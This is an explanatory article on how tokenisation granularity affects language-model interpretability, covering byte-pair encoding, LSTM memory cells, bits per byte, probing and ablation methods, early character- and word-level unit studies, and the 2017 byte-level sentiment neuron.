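# Tokenisation granularity and the interpretability of learned representations in language models

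## Input units, hidden units and ways to test what a unit represents

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token may be a byte, a character, a piece of a word or a whole word. Tokenisation granularity is how finely the text is divided into tokens, from bytes (finest) to whole words (coarsest).

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a language model represent. Some of these numbers track a property that a person can name. The best-known example is the sentiment unit, a single number in a 2017 byte-level model that tracks whether a review is positive or negative. Granularity matters because it determines how much of the text is grouped into units before the network processes it. A word-level model receives "unwatchable" as one item with its own learned vector, while a byte-level model receives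 eleven letters in a row and must build any representation of the word in its internal state. Changing the tokens can also affect prediction accuracy, the usefulness of the internal state for other tasks, and how easily a person can interpret that state, and a change that improves one of these may not improve the others.

### What the model predicts

A language model gives a whole text a probability by multiplying one conditional probability per token:

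p(t₁ … tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Training raises the probability p that the model assigns to the token that came next. The usual penalty is −log₂ p bits, so it is 1 bit for a token with probability 1/2, 5 bits for one with probability 1/32, and zero for one with probability 1. Nobody has to label the text for grammar or sentiment. If the network learns to represent such a property, that is because the property helped prediction or accompanied something that did.

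### One sentence, three cuts

Take the sentence "The film was unwatchable." The sign ␣ marks a space, and the subword cut is only illustrative, since real vocabularies differ.

| Cut | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | T h e ␣ f i l m ␣ w a s ␣ u n w a t c h a b l e . | 25 |
| Subwords | The / ␣film / ␣was / ␣un / watch / able / . | 7 |
| Words | The / film / was / unwatchable / . | 5 |

Of the three, word-level tokenisation gives the model the most information in advance. It fixes where words begin and end, and it gives each word its own vector, so the vectors for "film" and "movie" can be close despite their different spellings. But it discards the information in a word's spelling. Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2016), in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, point out that a word-level model starts with no sign that "eventful", "uneventful" and "uneventfully" are related. The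 word boundaries also depend on how someone chooses to define them. Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021), in *Between words and characters*, explain that "don't" can count as one token, as "do" plus "n't", or as three pieces if the software splits at the apostrophe.

Byte-level tokenisation gives the network little beyond the order of the symbols. A space is one of 256 possible values, and the network has to learn that it separates words, that f-i-l-m is a word, and what the word means. Every letter stays in the input, but the sequences are longer. In English, nearly every character is one byte, while a Cyrillic letter takes two. In a comparison in *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a subword token covered about 4.6 bytes on average, so a byte model had to process over four times as many steps for the same text.

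Subword tokenisation keeps common words whole and splits the rest. Here the pieces "un", "watch" and "able" happen to be morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of a word, but real subwords match morphemes only partly. According to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), pieces from the Unigram algorithm align well with reference divisions into morphemes, pieces from byte-pair encoding align somewhat less well, and these boundaries give byte-level models a useful head start in training. The network receives "watch" as a single index, without its letters, and can learn the spelling only indirectly, from other text.

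### Byte-pair encoding and unknown words

Most subword vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, which Philip Gage published as a compression method in 1994. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to cut up words:

1. Write every word of the training text as a sequence of characters, with a marker at its end.
2. Count all pairs of neighbouring symbols and merge the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it occurs.
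3. Repeat for a chosen number of merges. The vocabulary then holds the starting characters plus one symbol per merge.

The four words in their toy example are "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first merge joins "r" to the end-of-word marker. The next three build "lo", then "low", then "er" with its end marker. The word "lower" never occurred in this data, but the learned merges split it into "low" and "er".

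A word-level model cannot do this. It has a fixed vocabulary, typically 30,000 to 50,000 words in the translation systems that Sennrich and colleagues set out to improve, and replaces every other word with an "unknown" token. Enlarging the vocabulary helps only so far, because *Finding Function in Form* (Ling, Luís and colleagues, 2015) reports roughly 20 million distinct word forms in a copy of the English Wikipedia. If "unwatchable" is not in the vocabulary, the model receives "The film was", an unknown token and a full stop, without the one word that carried the opinion.

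This loss is often avoidable, since rare words tend to have familiar parts. When Sennrich and colleagues examined 100 rare German words, they found 56 compounds and 21 names. A byte-level model has no unknown words, because text in any script can be written with the same 256 byte values. Byte-pair encoding also has no unknown words if its merges start from bytes. If they start from characters, a character missing from the vocabulary can still be unknown.

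### Where the hidden units are

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a fixed-length list of numbers called its hidden state. Each number in the list is a hidden unit. At every step, the network computes a new list from the old one and the current token's vector. Whatever it retains of the text so far has to fit in that list, whether the text was split into 5 tokens or 25.

Plain recurrent networks learn long-range connections poorly, because the training signal tends to fade or blow up over many steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second list, the cell state c, with this update:

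cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The network computes the forget gate f, the input gate i and the candidate new content g from the current token and the previous hidden state. Both gates hold values between 0 and 1. A cell keeps its value over a long stretch of text if f stays near 1 and i stays near 0. An output gate then sets how much of each cell appears in the hidden state h, which feeds the next prediction. A cell can therefore store something while the matching entry of h is near zero, so it matters whether a researcher records the cells or h.

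With finer tokenisation, an LSTM has to retain information over more steps. With a forget gate at 0.9 and no new input, a cell keeps 59% of its value over the five word-level tokens of the example sentence, but 7% over the 25 bytes. To track a reviewer's mood across a paragraph, a byte-level LSTM needs a forget gate very close to 1 or regular new evidence of that mood.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, computes a vector for every token at each layer instead of keeping a single running state. Attention lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at earlier positions, and the model uses the last layer's vector at each position to predict the next token. A hidden unit is one entry of such a vector, or of the larger intermediate vector that each layer computes, and it takes a value at every token. For "unwatchable", a word-level transformer has one vector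 per layer, the subword cut above gives three, and a byte-level transformer has eleven. Getting a single representation of the word from several vectors requires a read-out, a rule such as "take the last vector" or "average them all", and the choice of rule can change the result.

### Bits per byte

Loss per token cannot compare models with different tokens, since one word is a bigger thing to guess than one letter. Bits per byte divides the total loss by the length of the text:

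bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (average bits per token)

Suppose a word-level model gives the five-byte token "␣film" a probability of 1/32. The token's surprisal is then 5 bits, or 1 bit per byte. A byte-level model makes five predictions for the same string. If it gives the correct bytes probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 1, their surprisals are 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 bits, which also total 5 bits. (A real network only approaches a probability of 1.) The string's total surprisal is the same under both models, but in the byte-level model most of it comes from the first byte and none from the last two.

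Losses are similarly uneven in real byte models. In the billion-parameter byte model of Wang and colleagues, 56.6% of bytes had a loss of at most 0.1 bits and 7.4% had a loss above 4 bits. For their subword model, the shares were 16.3% and 2.4%. Most of the difference vanished when they averaged the byte model's losses over the bytes that each subword token would cover, because the byte model had spread the same information over more steps.

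Bits per byte is not quite neutral between tokenisers, though many papers treat it as if it were. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, scored models that give every token equal probability. A byte model of this kind scores exactly 8 bits per byte. For byte-pair vocabularies on English web text, the score is lowest at about 24,000 tokens, so some tokenisers have an advantage before any learning.

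A lower score in bits per byte also doesn't guarantee a better model for other purposes. Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared one 24-layer network trained with 85 different tokenisers. The correlation between bits per byte and task score ran from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on school mathematics problems. A strong negative correlation would have meant that better prediction goes with better answers. Part of the reason is that bits per byte measures how well the model predicts the whole correct answer, including its wording, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks highest. Small differences in bits per byte between tokenisers are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the representations. If the test text for a word-level model has "unknown" in place of its rare words, the model never has to predict their spelling, so its score is for an easier text.

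### Composition and lookup

The choice of input unit may also affect what kind of function the network has to learn. In *Multiscale sequence modeling with a learned dictionary* (2017), van Merriënboer, Sanyal and colleagues argue that word-level and character-level models face different problems. A word-level model combines word meanings into a sentence meaning. That mapping is fairly smooth, so replacing "film" with "movie" barely changes the result. A character-level model must first map letters to the meanings of morphemes, where similar inputs do not lead to similar outputs. For example, "the", "then" and "they" start with the same letters but have unrelated meanings. Ling and colleagues give the examples of "butter" and "batter", which look alike but differ in meaning, and "rich" and "affluent", which share a meaning but hardly any letters.

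Getting from letters to meaning is therefore more like looking up a dictionary entry than calculating. A word-level model keeps its dictionary in a table of word vectors outside the hidden state, while a character-level model has to do the lookup in the same hidden units that carry the topic, grammar and mood of the text.

The link between form and meaning is weak. Pimentel, McCarthy and colleagues (2019), in *Meaning to Form*, trained one network to predict a word's pronunciation sound by sound, and another that also received a vector for the word's meaning. In English, knowing the meaning removed 3.2% of the uncertainty about the sounds, or 2.5% after controlling for part of speech. The figures for German and Dutch were somewhat higher, at most 5.3%. Some sounds do recur in words with related meanings, such as the "gl" of "gleam", "glisten" and "glow".

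But the English, German and Dutch words in that study each consisted of a single morpheme. In "unwatchable", "un" and "able" contribute to the meaning in regular ways, and only "watch" needs a pure lookup. So the argument applies much more to roots than to words in general, and it applies least to languages that build long words from regular parts.

A recurrent network can also learn the lookup. Ling and colleagues built word vectors with an LSTM that reads each word's letters in both directions, and compared them with an ordinary table of word vectors. The letter-based vectors gave lower perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, in all five languages. The scores were 57.4 against 59.4 in English, and 32.9 against 44.0 in Turkish, which expresses much of its grammar through suffixes. The English version used about 180,000 parameters for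 its vectors, against 4.3 million for the table. However, the network was given the word boundaries and only had to choose among the 5,000 most frequent words and "unknown", whereas a byte-level model reading an unbroken stream has neither advantage.

The lookup argument remains a conjecture about why character models lagged behind word models. Van Merriënboer and colleagues offer it alongside a simpler explanation, that character sequences are longer and harder to train on. They tried a character-level LSTM that can also read and predict longer strings from a learned dictionary. On a standard newspaper corpus, their full-sized network improved only slightly, from 1.43 to 1.42 bits per character, while one with half as many units improved from 1.48 to 1.41. This pattern fits the idea that spelling takes up capacity a small network needs for other things, but shorter sequences could also produce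 it.

### Four tests of a unit

A researcher who suspects that a hidden unit tracks sentiment can start with the simplest check, correlation. This involves running the model over labelled reviews and comparing the unit's values on positive and negative ones. If they differ, the unit's value helps predict the label. The result needs confirming on fresh text, because testing 1,000 units at a 1-in-100 threshold will produce about ten apparent matches by chance. Correlation also cannot separate properties that occur together. In the byte models of Wang and colleagues, for instance, large losses cluster near the boundaries of local chunks of text, so a unit that peaks at the ends of words may track either the boundary or the jump in uncertainty that comes with it.

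A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal states of a frozen model to predict a property. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of units, so high accuracy means that the property is present in a simple form. Low accuracy may mean either that the property is absent or that the probe is too weak to find it. Even a perfect probe does not show whether the model uses the information, which is the central question of Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Some studies he covers find that the model does, and others find that it does not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a state can contain leftovers from earlier computation that no later step uses.

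Ablation is the first test that changes the model's computation. The researcher removes the unit's contribution, often by setting it to zero, and measures what gets worse. If predictions that depend on sentiment get worse and the others don't, the model was relying on the unit. However, the unit may never be zero in normal operation, in which case some of the damage comes from putting the model in an unusual state. *reward-lens* (2026) also notes this weakness of zero ablation.

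A gentler test is to replace a unit's value with its value from another text. For example, a researcher could copy the unit's value from a run on "The film was dreadful" into a run on "The film was wonderful". If the model stops predicting praise, the unit was necessary for that prediction. Copying the value from "wonderful" into "dreadful" tests whether the unit is sufficient to restore the prediction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes both tests, which can give different results.

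Removing a property, rather than a single unit, may leave some of the information elsewhere in the state or damage correlated properties. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) treats both as measurable failures. If removing property A and removing property B change the output equally, the experiment cannot show which of them the model was using. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this problem the Rashomon effect.

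The last test is to hold the unit at a chosen value while the model writes. If a high value yields praise and a low value yields complaints, the unit can steer the output. This is the most vivid evidence of the four, but it is easy to overrate because it does not show that the model normally uses the unit this way, especially if the chosen value is extreme. It also does not show that "sentiment" is the right name, since a unit for star ratings or advertising copy could have much the same effect.

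### What a result entitles one to say

A unit can be sufficient to predict a label without being necessary to the model. If two units carry identical copies of the sentiment signal, either one gives a classifier full accuracy, but removing one may change nothing because the model can still use the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as OR logic. A unit can also be necessary without predicting the label. If it holds nearly the same value on every text, its value does not indicate sentiment, but later steps may still depend on it, and removing it then makes the model's predictions collapse.

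Information can also be present without being readable from any single unit. Let s be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let n be +1 for formal writing and −1 for informal writing, with all four combinations equally common. Suppose one unit stores s + n and another stores s − n. Their sum is 2s, so a linear probe recovers sentiment perfectly. The first unit alone reads 0 whenever sentiment and formality disagree, which is half of the reviews. A person who saw only that unit would have to guess on those and would classify 75% of all reviews correctly on average. Sentiment here is a direction across two units. In a large network the direction may involve thousands of units, which is why later researchers turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a state as a few active features from a large dictionary.

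## The first unit-by-unit studies of character and word models, 2015–2016

The early studies of single hidden units used networks small enough for a person to look through. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) examined the memory cells of character-level LSTMs. *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence* (Qian, Qiu and Huang, 2016) compared a word-level LSTM, a character-level LSTM and a word-level sentiment classifier.

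### Characters as a testbed

By 2015, experiments on toy problems had shown that an LSTM could hold a fact in a cell for a long time, but it was less clear whether ordinary training on real text would teach it to do so. Karpathy and colleagues were concerned about truncated backpropagation, a common shortcut that passes the training signal back through a limited number of steps. Their limit was 100 characters, so the networks never got a direct signal about anything further back.

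Karpathy and his colleagues called character-level models an "interpretable testbed" for studying recurrent networks. Word-level models predicted text better at the time, though Karpathy expected that to be temporary. Characters were attractive because a closing quotation mark, a bracket or a line break is a single token that often depends on one identifiable event earlier in the text, so an observer can say exactly what the network needs to remember.

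The standard corpora mix ordinary language with markup, so the researchers chose two texts at opposite extremes. Tolstoy's *War and Peace* has about 3.3 million characters of nearly plain English, while the Linux kernel source code, cut to about 6.2 million characters, is full of nested structure. They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (a simpler relative of the LSTM) with one to three layers. The LSTMs had 64 to 512 cells per layer, and a one-layer LSTM with 512 cells has about 1.3 million parameters. Both gated designs clearly outperformed the plain networks, and two layers outperformed one.

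### Cells that a person can name

To inspect a cell, they coloured each character of a text according to the cell's value at that point, from red for −1 to blue for +1, and then read the coloured text. Several cells had an obvious pattern:

- One started high at the beginning of each line and fell slowly with every character until the line break.
- One switched on inside quotation marks.
- In the kernel code, some switched on inside comments or strings, or inside the parentheses after an "if".
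- Another grew stronger as the code was indented more deeply.

The quotation cell stayed active through a passage of about 230 characters, more than twice the distance over which error signals were propagated during training. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on short quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

Their measurements of the gates are consistent with this. They counted a gate as open when its value was above 0.9, and found several cells whose forget gates were open almost all the time. But a forget gate of 0.9 is far too low to carry information through a 230-character quotation, because without new input a cell needs a value of about 0.997 to keep half its contents over 230 characters.

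*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy's blog post of May 2015, has more examples, from a model trained on Wikipedia's source text. One unit was active inside web addresses. Another was active inside the double square brackets that mark a link, but only after the second bracket. A third changed steadily from the start of a link to its end, so its value indicated the position within the link. The post's pictures show the hidden state h, whereas those in the paper show the cells.

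Karpathy could name no pattern in most cells. He estimated that about 5% had learned something interesting and interpretable, which would be roughly 77 of the 1,536 cells in a three-layer network with 512 cells per layer. The figure is an impression, since he gives no count and no criterion for "interpretable", and the paper does not give a share.

The line-position cell illustrates how tokenisation can make a feature easy to read. In a character-level model, every token advances the position by one, so a single value that falls at each step can track it. A subword model has to add up tokens of different lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count along a curve in six dimensions, not in a single unit.

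### What long-range memory was worth

Karpathy and colleagues also tested how much the LSTM's memory helped prediction by comparing it with a 20-gram model, which predicts the next character from counts of what followed the last 20 characters in the training text. If the LSTM benefited from text further back, it should predict better than this model.

The advantage was modest. If the published losses are in natural-log units, as is usual, the best LSTM scored about 1.56 bits per character on *War and Peace* against 1.72 for the 20-gram model, and 1.21 against 1.28 on the kernel code. Part of this gap may come from the 20-gram model's smoothing method, which was designed for words. The 20-gram file took up 3 gigabytes and the largest network 11 megabytes.

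The LSTM's advantage over the 20-gram model was also concentrated on characters where one would expect a memory to help. A chart in the 2016 workshop version of the paper ranks characters by the difference between the two models. On the kernel code, the LSTM's ten largest gains include both curly brackets, the closing round and square brackets, the semicolon, the tab and the space. On *War and Peace*, its largest gain is on the carriage return, which the line-position cell would help to predict. The 20-gram model did better mainly on capital letters and digits.

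Closing curly brackets allowed a comparison of the models at different distances, because the opening bracket may be hundreds of characters earlier. When the two brackets were at most 20 characters apart, the LSTM was only slightly better than the 20-gram model. Its advantage grew as the distance increased to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. Karpathy saw the same weakness over long distances in text that his models generated. A network trained on a mathematics textbook opened a proof and then closed it as a lemma. He attributed the error to the distance between the two commands.

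They then sorted the errors of their best LSTM on *War and Peace*, counting any character to which the model gave a probability below 0.5 as an error. There were about 140,000, or 42% of the test text. They removed them in stages, each time asking which errors an idealised helper could have fixed:

| Helper | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|
| Short-context models using at most the last 9 characters | 18% |
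| A memory of strings that had already appeared in the recent text | 6% |
| Better knowledge of rare words | 9% |
| Correct prediction of the character after a space, quotation mark or line break | 37% |

Karpathy and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the stages affects each group's share of the errors. Still, the largest group is errors at the start of a word, where the model has to choose the next word rather than finish spelling one.

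Their smallest LSTM, with about 50,000 parameters, made 44,000 more errors than the best one. A short-context model could have fixed 36,000 of these. The 26-fold increase in parameters therefore mostly improved local spelling and phrasing, and hardly changed the errors that required more memory. So the cells that are easiest to name, such as the quotation and line-position cells, probably account for a small part of what a larger network learns.

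### Word units and character units compared

Unlike Karpathy and colleagues, Qian and colleagues looked for grammar. They trained three LSTMs of 64 units each, two as language models and one as a sentiment classifier. The language models learned from treebanks, collections of sentences annotated for grammar, in languages from English to Chinese. The classifier learned from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and gave a single judgement after reading the whole sentence. Qian and colleagues fed sentences to each network, recorded the activity of its hidden state, memory cell and three gates, and matched that activity to linguistic labels.

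To see what a unit in the word model responded to, they drew a map of the vocabulary:

1. They reduced the word vectors to their three main dimensions of variation. The first two set each word's position on the page and all three set its colour, so words with similar grammar tend to sit together.
2. For one unit, they scaled each word's size by the logarithm of its frequency times the unit's average response to it (ignoring the sign).
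3. They made a word more transparent the weaker the unit's response to it was.

A person then looks for words shown in large, solid type. In the English model, these were determiners such as "a" for some units, and pronouns, prepositions or auxiliary verbs for others. Gate units in the French and Portuguese models also responded to determiners. The English determiner unit still responded when the words of the sentence were shuffled, so it was reacting to the word, not its place in a phrase.

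The map favours function words from the start because they are the most frequent words and it shows frequent words larger. However, the same kind of map for the sentiment classifier showed no strong response to function words in any of its 64 hidden units, so the method alone does not produce the pattern. The models also started from word vectors trained on Wikipedia, which may be the source of some of their sensitivity to word classes.

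Qian and colleagues report that one unit in the English word model is active for a preposition only when it introduces a noun phrase, as "in" does in "lives in the central area", and not when it belongs to the verb, as in "check it in". If so, the unit uses information about the preceding verb, which a fixed word vector does not contain. But in the sentence they display, the verbal uses are "ratchet up" and "spill over", while the other prepositions are "in", "with" and "for". A unit that merely distinguished "up" and "over" from "in", "with" and "for" would look the same there. Ruling that out would require comparing the same preposition in both uses.

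In English, Indonesian and Czech, they found one unit in the character model that responded to white space and another that separated vowels from consonants. They took the white-space unit as a sign that the model had learned to detect word boundaries. That is a generous interpretation, because the space is itself an input symbol and a unit can respond to it without representing words. Researchers later found units in larger character models whose activation peaks at the ends of words and morphemes. The vowel unit is more interesting because nothing in the input marks vowels as a group. The model presumably learned the grouping because vowels and consonants tend to be followed by different letters.

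Karpathy and colleagues found memory cells in character models that tracked position in the sequence. Qian and colleagues found such cells in a word model, and the sentiment classifier had them too.

### Part of speech at the last character

Besides studying single units, Qian and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict each word's part of speech from all 64 values together. They trained it on a random 90% of the words and tested it on the rest. For the character model, their read-out rule was to use the state at the last character of each word.

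The character model did well on this test. By the end of "unwatchable", a linear classifier could tell an adjective from a noun using the model's state, although the model had no explicit information about what a word is. The sentiment classifier did poorly, despite reading whole words and having the same number of units. Within the word model, the input and forget gates gave better results than the hidden state, and the memory cell gave the worst. Recording only memory cells, as Karpathy and colleagues did for their main examples, would therefore have been the least promising way to look for grammar.

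A good score should be judged against what a trivial method would achieve, but Qian and colleagues do not report a comparison with an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, later made this comparison for larger word-level LSTMs. On English newspaper text, guessing each word's most frequent tag was 89.9% accurate, and a classifier reading an LSTM with random weights reached 93.8%. They attribute the untrained network's score to memorisation, since its state still carries the identity of nearby words and a classifier with enough labelled examples can learn which tags go with them.

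This weakens the result for the word model more than for the character model, which has to carry the word's identity, or at least an informative ending such as "-ing" or "-ly", through several steps. But an untrained character LSTM may also retain the last few letters, so without testing one, nobody can tell how much of the score came from training.

### Objective or input unit

Qian and colleagues conclude that the training objective largely determines what linguistic knowledge a network acquires. Their comparison supports this for part of speech. The word-level and character-level language models both encoded part of speech well, but the word-level language model and the word-level sentiment classifier differed greatly in how well they encoded it.

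Zhang and Bowman tested the effect of the objective more carefully, keeping the training text and LSTM design fixed. The table shows how accurately a classifier could predict part of speech from the better of each network's LSTM layers, for networks trained on five million sentences. For the final column, the classifier was trained on only 1% of the labelled examples, which leaves less room for memorisation.

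| Training objective | All labels | 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next word, reading in both directions | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| Translate into German | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| Predict the next word, left to right only | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Predict the following sentence (skip-thought) | 94.3% | 86.0% |
| Reproduce the input (autoencoding) | 92.1% | 81.1% |
| None (random weights) | 93.8% | 74.5% |

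The objective matters, especially when labels are scarce. Yet the left-to-right language model, the closest to those Karpathy and Qian studied, scored below the translation network, which reads the sentence in both directions. Zhang and Bowman also point out that the test may favour language models, which have a loss at every word, because it requires a label at every word. The sentiment classifier is at the other extreme, with one loss per sentence and little need to keep a word's grammatical class.

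These experiments cannot settle whether the objective matters more than the input unit in general. Zhang and Bowman used only words as input. Qian and colleagues had no character-level sentiment classifier, so they could not check whether the objective has the same effect with both kinds of input. Part of speech is also useful for prediction in both language models. The input unit did affect which single units a person could name, since these followed word classes in the word model and classes of letters in the character model.

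### Small networks and hand-picked units

All of these results come from networks that are tiny by later standards, the smallest having only 64 units. In a larger network, the same property might have its own unit or be spread over hundreds.

The way they chose the units is a bigger problem. Qian and colleagues recorded five sets of 64 values, so each model has 320 candidates, and they did this across many languages. With so many candidates, a few will look selective by chance. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, describe this kind of visual inspection as subjective, impractical for a whole network, and poor at finding properties that several units carry jointly. *DeepBase* (2018), which describes a tool for testing units in bulk, notes that a pattern seen in a short string is only a guess. Karpathy called his own readings "slightly hand-wavy",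 because the hidden state is large and mostly distributed.

Neither study changed a unit to measure the effect on the network. The LSTM's advantage on carriage returns is consistent with its having a cell that tracks line position, but no one removed the cell to check whether the advantage disappeared. The quotation cell could be tracking something that accompanies quotation marks, such as the vocabulary of direct speech, rather than the marks themselves. Feeding the network dialogue without its opening mark would help separate these explanations. Setting the cell to its "outside" value halfway through a quotation would show whether the network relies on it to predict the closing mark.

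## The sentiment unit found in a byte-level model in 2017

The cells that Karpathy and colleagues could name in 2015 tracked things visible in the text, such as whether a quotation was still open. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported a unit that tracks whether a reviewer is pleased or annoyed, which no single symbol marks. They trained a byte-level model to predict the text of Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels, and found that one of its 4,096 units could classify film reviews as positive or negative with over 92% accuracy.

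### Why they chose bytes

Radford and colleagues were looking for a general representation of text, learned without labels, that a simple classifier could reuse for other tasks, rather than for an interpretable unit. A leading attempt at the time was skip-thought, which trains a network to predict the sentences before and after a given one. Skip-thought vectors still performed worse than models trained with labels for one particular task, even when only a few thousand labels were available. Radford and colleagues suspected that this was because skip-thought had learned from books, which have little in common with consumer reviews, and because the models were too small to keep fine detail. They therefore trained a large model on a very large corpus close to their target task, sentiment analysis.

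*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* gives simplicity and generality as reasons for using bytes. A revised version, submitted to a 2018 conference, explains the choice more fully. Word-level models were already known to learn useful word vectors, and the aim was to represent text of any length, with no built-in distinction between word parts, words, phrases, sentences and documents. A byte-level model suits that aim because its input is not divided into any of these units in advance.

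The researchers also wanted to test whether such a low-level objective would produce high-level representations at all. This was reasonable to doubt, because after "unwatchab", for example, the next byte is almost certain and the reviewer's mood doesn't help predict it. Mood matters mostly where a new word starts, such as after "The film was".

Tracking the reviewer's mood may reduce the loss only slightly. The average review in the corpus is about 460 bytes long, and the finished model's loss was 1.12 bits per byte, or roughly 520 bits per review. If tracking mood saved five bits per review, the loss would fall by about 1%. A small model might well use its capacity for spelling instead, as the smaller networks of Karpathy and colleagues seem to have done.

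### The model and its training

The corpus contained over 82 million Amazon product reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes after duplicates were removed. Radford and colleagues first compared smaller candidate models by how well they predicted text after one pass through the data. They then scaled up a single-layer multiplicative LSTM (mLSTM) to 4,096 units.

Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, had introduced this design. In an ordinary LSTM, the three gates and the candidate new content are each computed from the current token x and the previous hidden state h. The mLSTM replaces h in all four calculations with an intermediate list m:

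mₜ = (A xₜ) ⊙ (B hₜ₋₁)

A and B are learned matrices. Since x stands for a single byte, A x is a list of scaling factors specific to that byte, and the network multiplies the transformed hidden state by it, entry by entry. Each byte in an mLSTM therefore has its own rule for turning the old state into the new one, whereas in an ordinary LSTM the current byte can only add its contribution to that of the hidden state before the gates act. This is practical with bytes because there are at most 256 rules to learn.

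An mLSTM has five matrices that act on the previous state, compared with four in an LSTM. With 4,096 units, the five matrices hold 83.9 million weights. Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data*, a copy of the released model, lists 86,245,112 parameters, so nearly all of them are in these matrices.

Krause and colleagues argue that byte-specific rules help a network recover after a character it predicted badly. They tested this on a Wikipedia-based corpus by finding the 10% of characters that the models predicted worst. One step after such a character, the mLSTM's loss was 2.26 bits and a two-layer LSTM's was 2.48. This gap was twice the overall gap between the models (1.42 against 1.53 bits per character). For byte-level models, the start of many words is hard to predict. They also tested a byte-level mLSTM on a small Wikipedia corpus, and its score, once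 converted to word level, was comparable to those of word-level LSTMs with similar regularisation. On that evidence, reading bytes did not have to make predictions much less accurate.

Radford and colleagues trained their mLSTM with a million weight updates, each using 128 sequences of 256 bytes. The training signal therefore reached back at most 256 bytes, or roughly 45 English words, about half an average review. The network could still use information from further back because it carried its state from one sequence to the next. One pass through the data took about a month on four graphics processors, at 12,500 characters per second.

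### From a text to a prediction

To test the representation, they froze the model and used it to turn each text into a list of 4,096 numbers:

1. Replace every line break in the text with a space. In the training data, a line break marks the end of a review, so one in the middle of a text could make the model start afresh.
2. Put a line break and a space at the front and a single space at the end, to imitate the start and end of a review.
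3. Set the model's state to zero and run it over the text one byte at a time.
4. Take the final value of each memory cell.
5. Apply the tanh function, which squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. (The revised paper leaves this step out of its description.)

The read-out rule here is the last state, so the list for a 1,000-byte review holds the cells' values after the last byte. The researchers then trained a logistic regression on these lists, using labelled texts. This linear probe converts a weighted sum of the values in a list into a probability that the text is positive.

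For text classification, the researchers used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the classifier's weights, instead of the more common L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of their squares. They chose L1 because it worked better with very few labelled examples.

### Why an L1 penalty points to a single unit

The penalties differ most near zero. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Sparsity and L1 regularization* explain that L2 barely penalises a tiny weight, so the classifier gives small weights to nearly every unit that helps a little. Under L1, the penalty grows at the same rate however small the weight is, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless using its unit reduces the error by more than the penalty adds.

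Suppose one unit has the value +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and 100 other units each carry the same signal at a tenth of the strength. To give a positive review a total score of 1, the classifier can put a weight of 1 on the strong unit or a weight of 0.1 on each of the 100 weak ones. The L1 penalty is 1 for the first option and 10 for the second. The L2 penalty is 1 for both, but it reaches its minimum of 0.5 when the strong unit contributes half the score and the weak units together contribute the other half. L1 therefore concentrates the weight on the strong unit, while L2 spreads it over all 101 units.

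This also affects how many labels the classifier needs. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that with L1 the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. With L2, the number needed grows at least linearly for some problems, even when a threshold on one feature decides the label. In Ng's simulations with one relevant feature and 100 examples, the L1 classifier had a very low error with 1,000 features, while the L2 classifier's error approached 50%, which is chance level.

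An L2 penalty treats all directions alike, so rotating the whole 4,096-dimensional space would leave an L2 classifier's predictions unchanged. Only an L1 classifier gains when sentiment lies along one unit. Radford and colleagues therefore took the L1 classifier's advantage with few labels as a clue that most units were irrelevant to sentiment. According to *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the OpenAI post that announced the result, they noticed that the L1 classifier was using surprisingly few units, looked further and found that one was highly predictive by itself.

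However, this method would favour the strongest unit even if many others carried the same information. In the example above, the 100 weak units together are exactly as informative as the strong one, but the L1 classifier does not use them.

### Scores on sentiment and other tasks

The table compares the classifier on all 4,096 units with the best other result Radford and colleagues list for each test. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives a correlation with human ratings.

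| Test | Byte model | Best other result listed |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, positive or negative | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Movie-review sentences (MR) | 86.9 | 83.1 |
| Product-review sentences (CR) | 91.4 | 86.3 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, fine-grained labels | 52.9 | 53.6 |
| Subjective or objective sentence (SUBJ) | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Polarity of opinions (MPQA) | 88.5 | 93.3 |
| IMDB, full film reviews | 92.88 | 94.09 |
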